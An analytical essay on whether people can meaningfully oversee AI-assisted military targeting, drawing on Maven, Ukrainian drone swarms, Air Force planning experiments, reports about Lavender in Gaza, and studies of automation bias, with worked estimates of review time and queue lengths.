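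In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also cites this result as evidence of Maven's power. The efficiency is impressive, but the result does not show whether 20 people can check the information as thoroughly as 2,000.

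The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

### What the language model did

Sources disagree about the role of language models, the technology behind chatbots, in choosing targets. Maven's language-model functions ran on Claude, from the American company Anthropic. Defense One considers Claude an add-on because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate language models. It reports, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, that Claude helps other parts of the system work together and does not directly recommend targets.

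Klare writes that commanders can use Maven combined with Claude to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Washington Post report that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. Another Decoder article, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, attributes roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day to Claude itself.

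Part of the disagreement may be about what "the system" means. Klare and the Post describe Maven with Claude inside it, which doesn't show that Claude did the ranking. The claim about 1,000 suggestions looks the weakest, because the figure is close to the number of targets US forces struck that day with Maven's help. The claim may credit Claude with the work of Maven as a whole.

Even if Defense One is right, the language model may have mattered a great deal. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said language models can absorb thousands of image detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Such a model influences what a commander focuses on, even if it never recommends a target. The Pentagon has since ordered its contractors to remove Claude after a dispute over limits on its use, but another company's model could do the same work.

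### Swarms

With CEC or Maven, a person can normally look at a track or a proposed target before an attack. In a swarm, the weapons share data and divide the targets among themselves, so there may be no central decision for anyone to inspect.

Suppose drone A is 2 kilometres from target 1 and 3 kilometres from target 2. Drone B is 2.5 kilometres from target 1 and 6 kilometres from target 2. On its own, A would attack target 1, which is nearer. But if the drones are programmed to minimise their combined distance, A takes target 2 and B takes target 1, for a total of 5.5 kilometres instead of 8. If B crashes on the way, A may switch back to target 1.

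To find out why drone A attacked target 2, an investigator would need to know what data drone B had sent, and when. Nobody approved the pairing of drone A with target 2. A person can still limit the area, the types of target and the number of drones beforehand, and designers can require approval for each strike. If they do, the drones propose how to divide the targets, and a person can review that proposal.

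Many groups of drones that news reports call swarms don't work like this. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Serhii Kupriienko of the Ukrainian software company Swarmer calls a group a swarm only if every drone has full information about all the others and can make decisions independently, without a leader. Under that definition, a Russian mass drone attack doesn't count as a swarm just because many drones arrive together. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack could not have been dividing targets by radio, because none was transmitting.

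InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg article, describes a less obvious case, a demonstration on a farm in Maryland. An operator picked five points on the image of a tank and pressed a button. Five drones from Auterion then flew the last 200 metres without further control and hit the tank one after another with chalk in place of explosives. Because a person had chosen the tank and all five points, this is closer to last-mile guidance for five drones at once than to a swarm that divides up targets.

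Ukraine has the clearest record of using something like a true swarm in combat. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a typical mission with Swarmer's software. A person marks the area to attack, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position, and two drones carrying explosives follow. The drones determine among themselves which of the two attacks and when.

Most missions with these small swarms involve three drones, some have involved eight, and tests have reached 25, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Firstpost reports that Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says this is not yet a full-scale swarm in the strictest sense. That seems fair, although even three drones raise the problem of inspecting their decisions.

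The published mission counts are for Swarmer's technology in general, not swarm attacks specifically. Straight Arrow News reports more than 10,000 missions and Ukraine's Arms Monitor more than 100,000. The company first supplied its software for laying mines remotely.

Accounts of the person's role also differ. The Decoder reports that the drones operate without ongoing human intervention, while Swarmer, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, says a human authorises the final strike. Both could be true if the operator authorises the strike when marking the area, but the approval would then come before the drones determine which of them will attack and when.

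Other countries seem to be further behind. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, urge the alliance to follow Ukraine's example quickly. The Pentagon was still testing a "semi-autonomous" swarm programme in May 2026, according to Stanley's testimony. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reports that the US Army carried out coordinated drone strikes in a live-fire demonstration in Germany in November but was still evaluating options for future units.

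In March, Chinese state television showed a full demonstration of a swarm system called Atlas, but a televised demonstration can't show how the system would perform in a war. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, cites a warning from a Chinese state-owned electronics company that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being effective in combat.

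### What sharing gains and what it costs

Sharing data gives a force a wider view as well as earlier warning. In the 1994 tests, CEC ships kept tracking targets behind jamming because some ships saw them from other angles. Later that year, a networked aircraft extended the picture over mountains that blocked the ships' radars.

Shared data can also expose mistakes. An analyst who doubts a yellow box in Maven can look for radar or signals data about the same place without switching programs. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. A force can use the time that shared data saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

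Better access to data doesn't guarantee less harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American use of military AI in Somalia. It was written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm to civilians. Its headline reports that harm increased after the AI was introduced, but the timing alone doesn't show that the AI caused the increase.

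Updates in flight correct a weapon's course more readily than its choice of target. New radar measurements can keep an interceptor on course for a moving aircraft even if that aircraft is friendly. To prevent the hit, someone has to notice the mistake in time and have a command link to the missile.

The network can also introduce errors. CEC's designers found that a rate of false tracks that one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, so they added further processing to remove the false tracks. In tests in 2015 and 2016, some CEC messages did not reach every ship under certain conditions, which left crews with inconsistent pictures. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, warned that this could affect how weapons are aimed, but still judged the system effective overall.

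The most serious problem for oversight is that each stage relies on the labels from the stage before. If image-recognition software mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher and the analyst misses the error, the next algorithm ranks aircraft for an attack on a launcher. The munitions specialist then picks a weapon suitable for a launcher, and the lawyer assesses a strike on one. The algorithm, the specialist and the lawyer may all perform well, and the commander may take their agreement as confirmation that the object is a launcher, although none of them has checked.

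The original label may also be much older than the attack. A US database still listed a school in Minab, Iran, as a military site when a missile hit it in February 2026. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Maven is thought to have adopted this label, and that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part. According to The Decoder, an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Linking the two might have brought the note to a reviewer's attention. Reviewers also need to see where a label came from and when it was last checked, because a seven-year-old label can otherwise look current.

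## How much time a person has to judge

Checking where a label came from takes time, and a crew under attack may have only seconds. Its decision window is the time between the first usable information about a target and the last moment at which a person can still change the outcome. For a ship defending itself against an incoming missile, a short formula gives the length of that window:

decision window = (detection range − decision range) ÷ closing speed − system delay

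The detection range is the missile's distance from the ship when a sensor first picks it up. The decision range is the missile's distance at the last moment the crew can decide to fire and still leave the interceptor enough time to reach it. Closing speed is how fast the missile approaches the ship. System delay is the time that computers, radios and launchers take.

Suppose a missile approaches at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The crew has to decide by the time it is 9 kilometres away, and the system delay is 10 seconds. The ship's own radar detects the missile at 30 kilometres, which is roughly where a missile skimming the waves rises above the horizon. The missile takes 70 seconds to cover the 21 kilometres to the decision point, so after subtracting the delay, the crew has 60 seconds to judge. If a distant aircraft detects the missile at 150 kilometres and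 shares the data, the crew has 460 seconds, or nearly eight minutes.

| Missile speed | Ship's own radar (30 km) | Remote sensor (150 km) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 60 seconds | 460 seconds |
| 900 metres per second | 13 seconds | 147 seconds |

Shared data can therefore give a person much more time to judge, and most of that gain remains even when the network is slow. If the crew has to wait another 12 seconds for the next Link 16 report, it still has 448 of its 460 seconds.

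The table understates the difficulty of the fast missile because it keeps the decision range at 9 kilometres. The slow missile takes 30 seconds to cover that distance. If the interceptor needs the same 30 seconds against the fast missile, the crew has to decide while the missile is at least 27 kilometres away. The ship's own radar then leaves about 3 seconds, which is less than the system delay. The remote sensor still leaves about two minutes. Against fast missiles, a person may therefore be able to judge the target only if the ship receives shared data.

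Early detection doesn't always give the crew enough evidence to judge. At 150 kilometres, a track may show only that something is approaching. If the evidence that it is a missile and not an aircraft arrives when the object is 40 kilometres away, the crew has 93 seconds to weigh that evidence, however early the first warning came. The crew can still use the earlier minutes to call the object by radio or ask another ship's crew what they see.

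### How the extra time gets used up

The calculation so far assumes one missile. If eight arrive together and the crew judges them one after another, the 460 seconds allow less than a minute for each, which is about what the crew had for a single missile when the ship relied on its own radar.

In a planned attack on a building or a parked launcher, the time for each target depends mainly on how many targets there are and how many people review them, because no incoming missile sets a deadline. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day, about the number that US forces struck with Maven's help on the first day of the Iran campaign. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 167 hours, which would keep seven people busy around the clock. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours.

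Nobody can review targets without breaks, so more staff would be needed in practice. If each reviewer works an eight-hour shift and spends 70% of it on reviews, the ten-minute version needs about 30 people a day.

With fewer people, a queue forms. It forms even when the reviewers have enough time on average, because targets arrive in bunches. Suppose targets reach one reviewer at random moments and each review takes exactly ten minutes. If *b* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

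average wait = review time × b ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

| Targets per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 4.2 | 70% | 12 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 95 minutes |
| 6 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising the arrival rate from 3 targets an hour to 5.7 nearly doubles the work but makes the wait 19 times as long. Once targets arrive faster than people can review them, the queue never clears. Three reviewers working around the clock can handle 432 of the 1,000 targets in a day, which leaves 568 waiting when the next day's 1,000 begin to arrive.

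A commander in that position can add reviewers, discard proposals, let targets wait until the information about them is out of date, or shorten the reviews. Three people can keep up if they spend just over four minutes on each target. Shortening the reviews is easiest because it needs no extra staff or formal rule change, and every target still gets a human signature. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Part of her concern is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

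### How many weapons one person can supervise

Researchers have studied the same problem with people who supervise several vehicles at once. One early rule estimates how many robots a person can handle by dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time it needs from the person. If a robot works for four minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can handle about eight. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olson and Wood, who proposed the rule, also found a plateau of about eight robots in a simulated search task, though they expected it to vary widely with the task.

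Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that estimates of how many drones one operator can control have to include the time each drone spends waiting for the operator's attention, because a long enough wait could make the system fail.

A simulator for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, allowed a more direct test. Cummings describes how the operator followed the missiles on a map and sent them to new targets when the situation changed. In an experiment, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. That fits the queue table, where at 70%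 the average target already waits longer than its review takes.

A programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether one person could supervise a much larger number of robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied "swarm commanders" who each directed about 100 ground and air robots at US Army urban training sites. The researchers estimated the commanders' workload from several components, including mental effort and speech. According to Oregon State University, the commanders also reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. Their estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but they completed their missions.

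These results are compatible with the Navy's because the two groups had different jobs. The Navy operators redirected individual missiles, while the swarm commanders chose from a set of ready-made tactics, called "plays", and the robots worked out the details. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, reports that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if people command it as a group. ZME Science reports that the overload in the DARPA exercise often came from devising new tactics or reassigning tasks, rather than from the number of robots.

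The meaning of "one person" also depends on who counts as supervising. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the work of another team in the same programme, which divided its people among five roles. The commander set the mission but left direct command of the swarm to a separate operator. A third role was "swarm health engineer".

The DARPA result is impressive as a test of control, but it is little evidence of how well a person can judge targets. Choosing a play for 100 robots is one decision. If each robot then proposed a target, the commander would have up to 100 more decisions to make, and completing the mission wouldn't show that those decisions were sound.

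### Battle plans in eight seconds

In experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force has measured how much faster software can produce options for people to choose from. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes the three experiments in 2025. The first covered which actions are possible and permissible against an object, the second covered the best weapon for a target, and the third covered complete plans, which the military calls courses of action.

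The Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed in the first experiment, with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, staff using traditional methods drew up three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference per plan. But a general in the programme told reporters that not all the AI's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and he expected people to have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

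That checking would remove most of the speedup. If a person needs one minute to check each plan (an invented figure, and a short time to find a subtle error), ten plans take just over ten minutes to produce and check. The gain per plan falls from 400-fold to about fivefold. Making the software a hundred times faster would hardly change this, because the person's checking takes up almost all the remaining time.

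The number of options also makes judging them difficult. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley's official account of the second experiment, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Even at 20 seconds per solution, a person would need more than 33 hours to review one tool's output. In practice, software would have to rank the solutions and show people only a few, so the ranking would matter as much as the final choice.

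The third experiment seems to favour the machines on quality too. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48% were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. This compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance. The conditions also favoured the software, as the colonel in charge acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, along with about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand. Planning staff do sometimes face unfamiliar problems under stress, so the result has some relevance, but in combat nobody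 will have cleaned up the data on an enemy's movements in advance. Producing these plans is also only one of 13 steps towards an order a unit can carry out.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in a two-week experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the tool, it completed five or six in that time. This is one participant's estimate, and a week's practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the gain is much closer to the first experiment's sevenfold than to 400-fold, as one would expect when people remain part of the process. The full analysis was unfinished when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. A later experiment in the series found that a well-designed team of people and machines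 can free up an operator's mental resources, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which reports the finding, gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

The most useful figure for oversight would be how often operators noticed a faulty plan before choosing it. The Air Force has not published that figure, though it has published the tools' speed and the share of plans that were viable.

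### The 20-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known claim about very short reviews concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants whom the army might kill. Fortune (2024) explains that the army had previously allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment showed that the person was a senior Hamas operative. The reported change greatly increased the number of people to review.

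Abraham's sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one of them said that the human role was often a "rubber stamp" and that they would normally spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The figure is one officer's estimate of their own practice, not a measured average, although +972 Magazine's later *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers".

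Ynetnews reports that Abraham's sources also said the army had checked a random sample and found Lavender to be 90% accurate. If that is right, about one in ten of the people it marked were not militants. Checking only a person's sex would not catch any of the men marked by mistake.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army uses no AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. According to a fuller reply, IDF (2024, updated October 2026), an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under these rules, a person's listing in the database can never be the sole basis for an attack.

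On part of the disagreement, both sides could be accurate, because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what they say people did in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, also finds the accounts partly compatible and identifies the open question as whether analysts properly vet a target between the machine's initial assessment and the strike. But the two sides directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and the IDF's statements don't specify how long a review lasts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The 20-second figure is credible as testimony, but nobody can say how typical it was.

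Having a person review every AI-generated target appears feasible, at least for a list of names, although another Israeli intelligence source called it "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Spending ten minutes on each of 30,000 people would take 5,000 hours, or just over four weeks for 30 analysts working 40-hour weeks. Ten minutes may be far too short to establish that someone belongs to an armed group, but it is 30 times as long as 20 seconds. The analysts could do this work before anyone planned a strike, leaving only some questions, such as who else is in the house, until shortly before the attack.

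### When is human review too slow?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that human review can be a military disadvantage. Software can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing, but a person still needs time to decide. An enemy that lets machines decide therefore completes the whole cycle from observation to action faster. The article calls rubber-stamp approval the worst arrangement because it delays the attack without making it safer. It does not call for removing people everywhere, and its main example is defence against cyberattacks, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

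The case for automatic fire is strongest in close defence. With a window of 13 seconds, a crew can hardly do more than read a symbol and press a button. If the window is negative, as it is when the ship's own radar detects the fast missile, a crew that must approve each shot cannot fire in time. Human control then has to come before automatic fire begins, as White argues. A remote sensor can weaken the case for automatic fire, however, so commanders should work out the window for the sensors they have before deciding that people are too slow.

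The argument fails for planned strikes because delaying each attack doesn't necessarily reduce the number of attacks a force can carry out. A ten-minute review makes each strike ten minutes later, but with enough reviewers working on different targets at the same time, the force can carry out just as many strikes in a day. In US Army exercises, about 20 Maven users matched the work of roughly 2,000 staff. An armed force that saves that many people can reassign 30 of them, enough to review 1,000 targets a day.

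Checking a target is usually much easier than finding it. Software may search thousands of satellite images to find one suspected launcher, and a reviewer can then look at that one place, compare it with a recent photograph and check the date of the label. The Cipher Brief also poses the dilemma that there is little point in using the machine if reviewers redo its work, and little point in having reviewers if they don't. This dilemma is real only when the reviewer has no evidence apart from the machine's conclusion, or has no time to look at the evidence.

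Mobile targets allow an intermediate amount of time for review. If a missile launcher will stay in place for half an hour, a person can spend ten minutes reviewing the target and still leave time to attack it, but not if the review first waits 45 minutes in a queue. A force can shorten the wait for launchers by reviewing them before buildings, without shortening any of the reviews.

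## Where human judgement can enter, and whether it changes the outcome

A longer review makes a difference only if the reviewer can still change the outcome and has a reason to do so. People can influence an attack at eight main points, from the design of the weapon to the review after the strike. The table compares two weapons at each point. The stand-alone weapon is a drone without a command link that searches a valley for armoured vehicles. The networked weapon is a missile that operators can redirect in flight, and its target is a launcher that image-recognition software found under some trees.

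| Point | Stand-alone drone: who decides, and what they see | Networked missile: who decides, and what they see | What people can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Developers and testers see results for the whole weapon | Several developers see results mainly for their own parts | Everything |
| Target profile | Developers and staff see test pictures | The same people, plus analysts who see individual objects | Drone: the profile, until launch. Missile: a wrong label, until it is too late to redirect |
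| Rules of engagement | Commanders and lawyers see a description of likely targets | The same people, plus staff who apply the rules to each target | Drone: the rules, until launch. Missile: the rules, during the operation |
| Mission limits | A commander sees maps and recent photographs | A commander sees a live picture | Drone: the limits, until launch. Missile: the limits, while the command link works |
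| Target nomination | Software decides and nobody sees the object | Software proposes and an analyst sees a list | Drone: nothing. Missile: the proposal |
| Approval or veto | A commander approves the mission without seeing the object | An officer sees the label and some of the data behind it | Drone: the launch. Missile: the attack |
| Abort in flight | Nobody | An operator sees updated data | Drone: nothing. Missile: the hit |
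| Review afterwards | Investigators see wreckage and mission settings | Investigators also see logs, if someone kept them | Only future attacks |

During design and testing, people can change anything, but they have to guess where the weapon will fight. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that machine-learning models get worse unpredictably and without warning in conditions unlike their training. The drone's testers can at least try the complete weapon. The missile depends on radars, databases and recognition software that different suppliers may update at different times, so it may be used with a combination that nobody has tested.

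Rules of engagement are orders about what forces may attack and under what conditions. Suppose a rule forbids attacks on vehicles near civilians. Staff in the network can apply it by looking at the video, but the drone's software can apply it only if it can recognise civilians. If it can't, the commander has to keep the drone away from places where civilians may be, which turns the rule into a mission limit.

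The two weapons differ most at target nomination. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think tank report, describes software that combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst with this list knows far more about each target than anyone knows about the object the drone has picked.

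But the list also determines what the analyst considers. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, distinguishes automation bias from what it calls a "triage trap". With automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommends it. In a triage trap, the software has already removed the alternatives. If it labels an object a launcher and ranks "water tanker" as the second most likely label, the second label is never shown, so even a more attentive commander would not see it.

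The ability to abort or redirect an attack can be a real gain. Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* noted that for the Tactical Tomahawk, the redirectable cruise missile described earlier, "a layer of human control will be needed where none previously existed". However, an operator has little reason to use that control unless they learn something new after launch. If the screen still shows the same label from the same source, the operator will probably let the missile continue.

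A review after a strike can prevent a repeat, and it matters for accountability. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that commanders and analysts must answer for a strike even if nobody explicitly decided on it. But reviewers need a standard for judging their conduct. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, finds no such standard in published Australian doctrine for a commander who approves an AI recommendation when the whole process takes under 90 seconds. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, call for decision logs that auditors can check. These logs would be most useful if they recorded what the person saw and for how long, because a record of the click alone doesn't show whether the person decided carefully.

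The table overstates the network's advantage in two rows, because approval of a specific object and abort in flight need a command link but not shared data. A drone that searches with its own camera could send a picture to an operator and wait for an answer.

### Approval and veto when the person is busy or unsure

Approval and veto differ in what happens when the person does nothing. On a ten-level scale of automation that Cummings and Guerlain use, the computer acts at level 5 only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time.

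Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are valid and 10 are mistakes. The reviewer runs out of time before reaching 40 of them, and is unsure about another 20 and takes no action on those. The reviewer makes a clear decision on the other 40, accepting all 38 valid targets and catching one of the two mistakes. These numbers are invented, but more of the mistakes fall among the doubtful cases, as one would expect.

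| What the reviewer does | Valid targets | Mistakes | Attacked under approval | Attacked under veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reaches the proposal | 36 | 4 | None | All 40 |
| Stays unsure and takes no action | 16 | 4 | None | All 20 |
| Makes a clear decision | 38 | 2 | 38 valid, 1 mistake | 38 valid, 1 mistake |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 38 valid, 1 mistake | 90 valid, 9 mistakes |

The same person with the same opinions allows one mistaken attack under approval and nine under veto. But under approval, the force also leaves 52 valid targets alone. That may be acceptable if the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, but if they are missiles approaching a ship, leaving them alone could kill the crew.

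Doubt and fear of blame further strengthen the default. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A nervous reviewer can avoid blame by withholding approval when an attack requires it, or by letting the attack go ahead when the reviewer's only power is to veto it.

The outcome can depend on what happens if the human does not act. In a Cold War false alarm recounted in Jensen and Sharp's *Reentering the Loop* (Lieber Institute), Soviet computers reported incoming missiles and rated the data as highly reliable, but an officer declined to pass the warning on. He only had to withhold a report. If the warning had gone up automatically unless he stopped it, he would have had to overrule the computers within a time limit.

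Jensen and Sharp expect people to become more hesitant to override autonomous weapons as the weapons prove more accurate. They also want to hold people responsible for interventions that turn out badly, unless the decision was justifiable at the time. That exception is important because if an armed force punishes wrong vetoes but never punishes a failure to veto, its operators will learn not to veto.

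Approval loses its advantage over veto if reviewers feel they have to clear the queue. If the reviewer in the example approves the 60 unread and doubtful proposals at the end of the shift, the force makes nine mistaken attacks, the same number as under veto. Commanders who want approval to work must therefore accept that some proposals will expire unanswered.

### What experiments have found about automation bias

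Cummings and Guerlain tested the problem by giving 64 engineering students a strike decision. Each student had to choose which missile in flight to redirect to a newly discovered target, using a printed chart of missiles and targets. In one of two trials, the chart also had symbols showing an algorithm's rating of how well each missile suited the new target. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the algorithm had not used and that made its recommendation wrong.

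The recommendations made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong (p = 0.024, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if the quality of the advice made no difference). They decided just as quickly in those cases, despite the conflicting intelligence. The experiment can't show that the advice caused the errors, because weighing extra intelligence may have made the task harder anyway. Because of the risk that wrong advice would cause errors, Cummings and Guerlain left recommendations out of their next prototype, in which software listed the missiles that could reach the target and the operator chose one.

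*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger test with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

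The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had about a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while complete beginners tend to be averse to it and experts rely on it about the right amount.

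The data do not fully support that explanation of the curve. The supposedly averse beginners followed AI advice more often than the supposedly well-calibrated experts did. Switching is also not necessarily an error, since some participants correctly accepted good advice. In practice rounds without time pressure, participants had identified only 53% of aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

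Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they counted errors, using only rounds in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

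Those rates understate how often wrong advice changes a correct answer, because they include participants whose first answer was already wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice changed a correct answer about 11% of the time among cadets and 35% among the public. This rough correction makes the cadets' advantage look larger.

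Kahn and colleagues think military education and training may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft, and people who can do a task need less advice. The cadets did respond sensibly to information about the adviser's quality, switching their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to believe because the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, so 229 rejections would mean they turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count probably includes cadets who had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

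*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closest to a real targeting task. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that militaries use for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The researchers found no automation bias.

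This is evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines, but it doesn't show that they catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose they approve 70% of the strikes that officers recommend and 60% of those that the AI recommends. They are warier of the AI, but they could still be approving most of its errors, and most of the officers' errors too. According to a reader's summary of the paper, posted on Schneier's site, people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy also approved more strikes. A human decision can therefore make an attack more likely for reasons unrelated to the quality of the intelligence.

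### From the laboratory to combat

These results could overstate automation bias in combat, because targeting officers are experts with a great deal at stake and many experiments test people who have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic work from their own field, the bias was much weaker or absent.

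The experiments could also understate the bias. In the aircraft task, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice. A Maven user sees the yellow box first, so the software's label can influence how they look at the object from the start. The AI in the survey was also wrong about half the time, whereas a system that armed forces use should be right far more often. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

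Participants in the aircraft experiment also couldn't make errors of omission, such as missing a threat because no alarm sounded. When a weapon will attack unless a person vetoes it, the equivalent error is failing to stop an attack, so errors of omission are especially important for autonomous weapons. None of these experiments tested people late in a long shift, after many earlier reviews.

The results indicate that wrong advice can change correct answers and that trained people can resist it more often than the public, but they don't establish a fixed error rate for soldiers. Neither the cadets nor the Israeli participants accepted the advice automatically. The reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza could still be accurate, because someone who distrusts AI may approve its proposals quickly if they have no time to do more.

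### Does a network strengthen control or thin it out?

Supporters of networks point to the bottom half of the table, where people can inspect the target, refuse it and call off the missile. Jensen and Sharp argue that states should build "reentry" pathways into autonomous weapons, because a commander who cannot turn a weapon off cannot be held responsible for what it does. A network can also give the operator a reason to intervene. For example, a second drone's camera may show children getting out of a vehicle after the missile has left, and the operator can redirect the missile.

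Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, gives an example of human judgement without AI support in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). He was commanding a platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, during a 27-hour firefight, when radio intercepts, snipers with high-powered scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting machines decide to kill.

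Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) makes the opposing case. It uses the term "distributed agency" for decisions that come from people and machines interacting. Neither has full control, because the software's output influences what people notice and consider, and people's earlier choices influenced the software.

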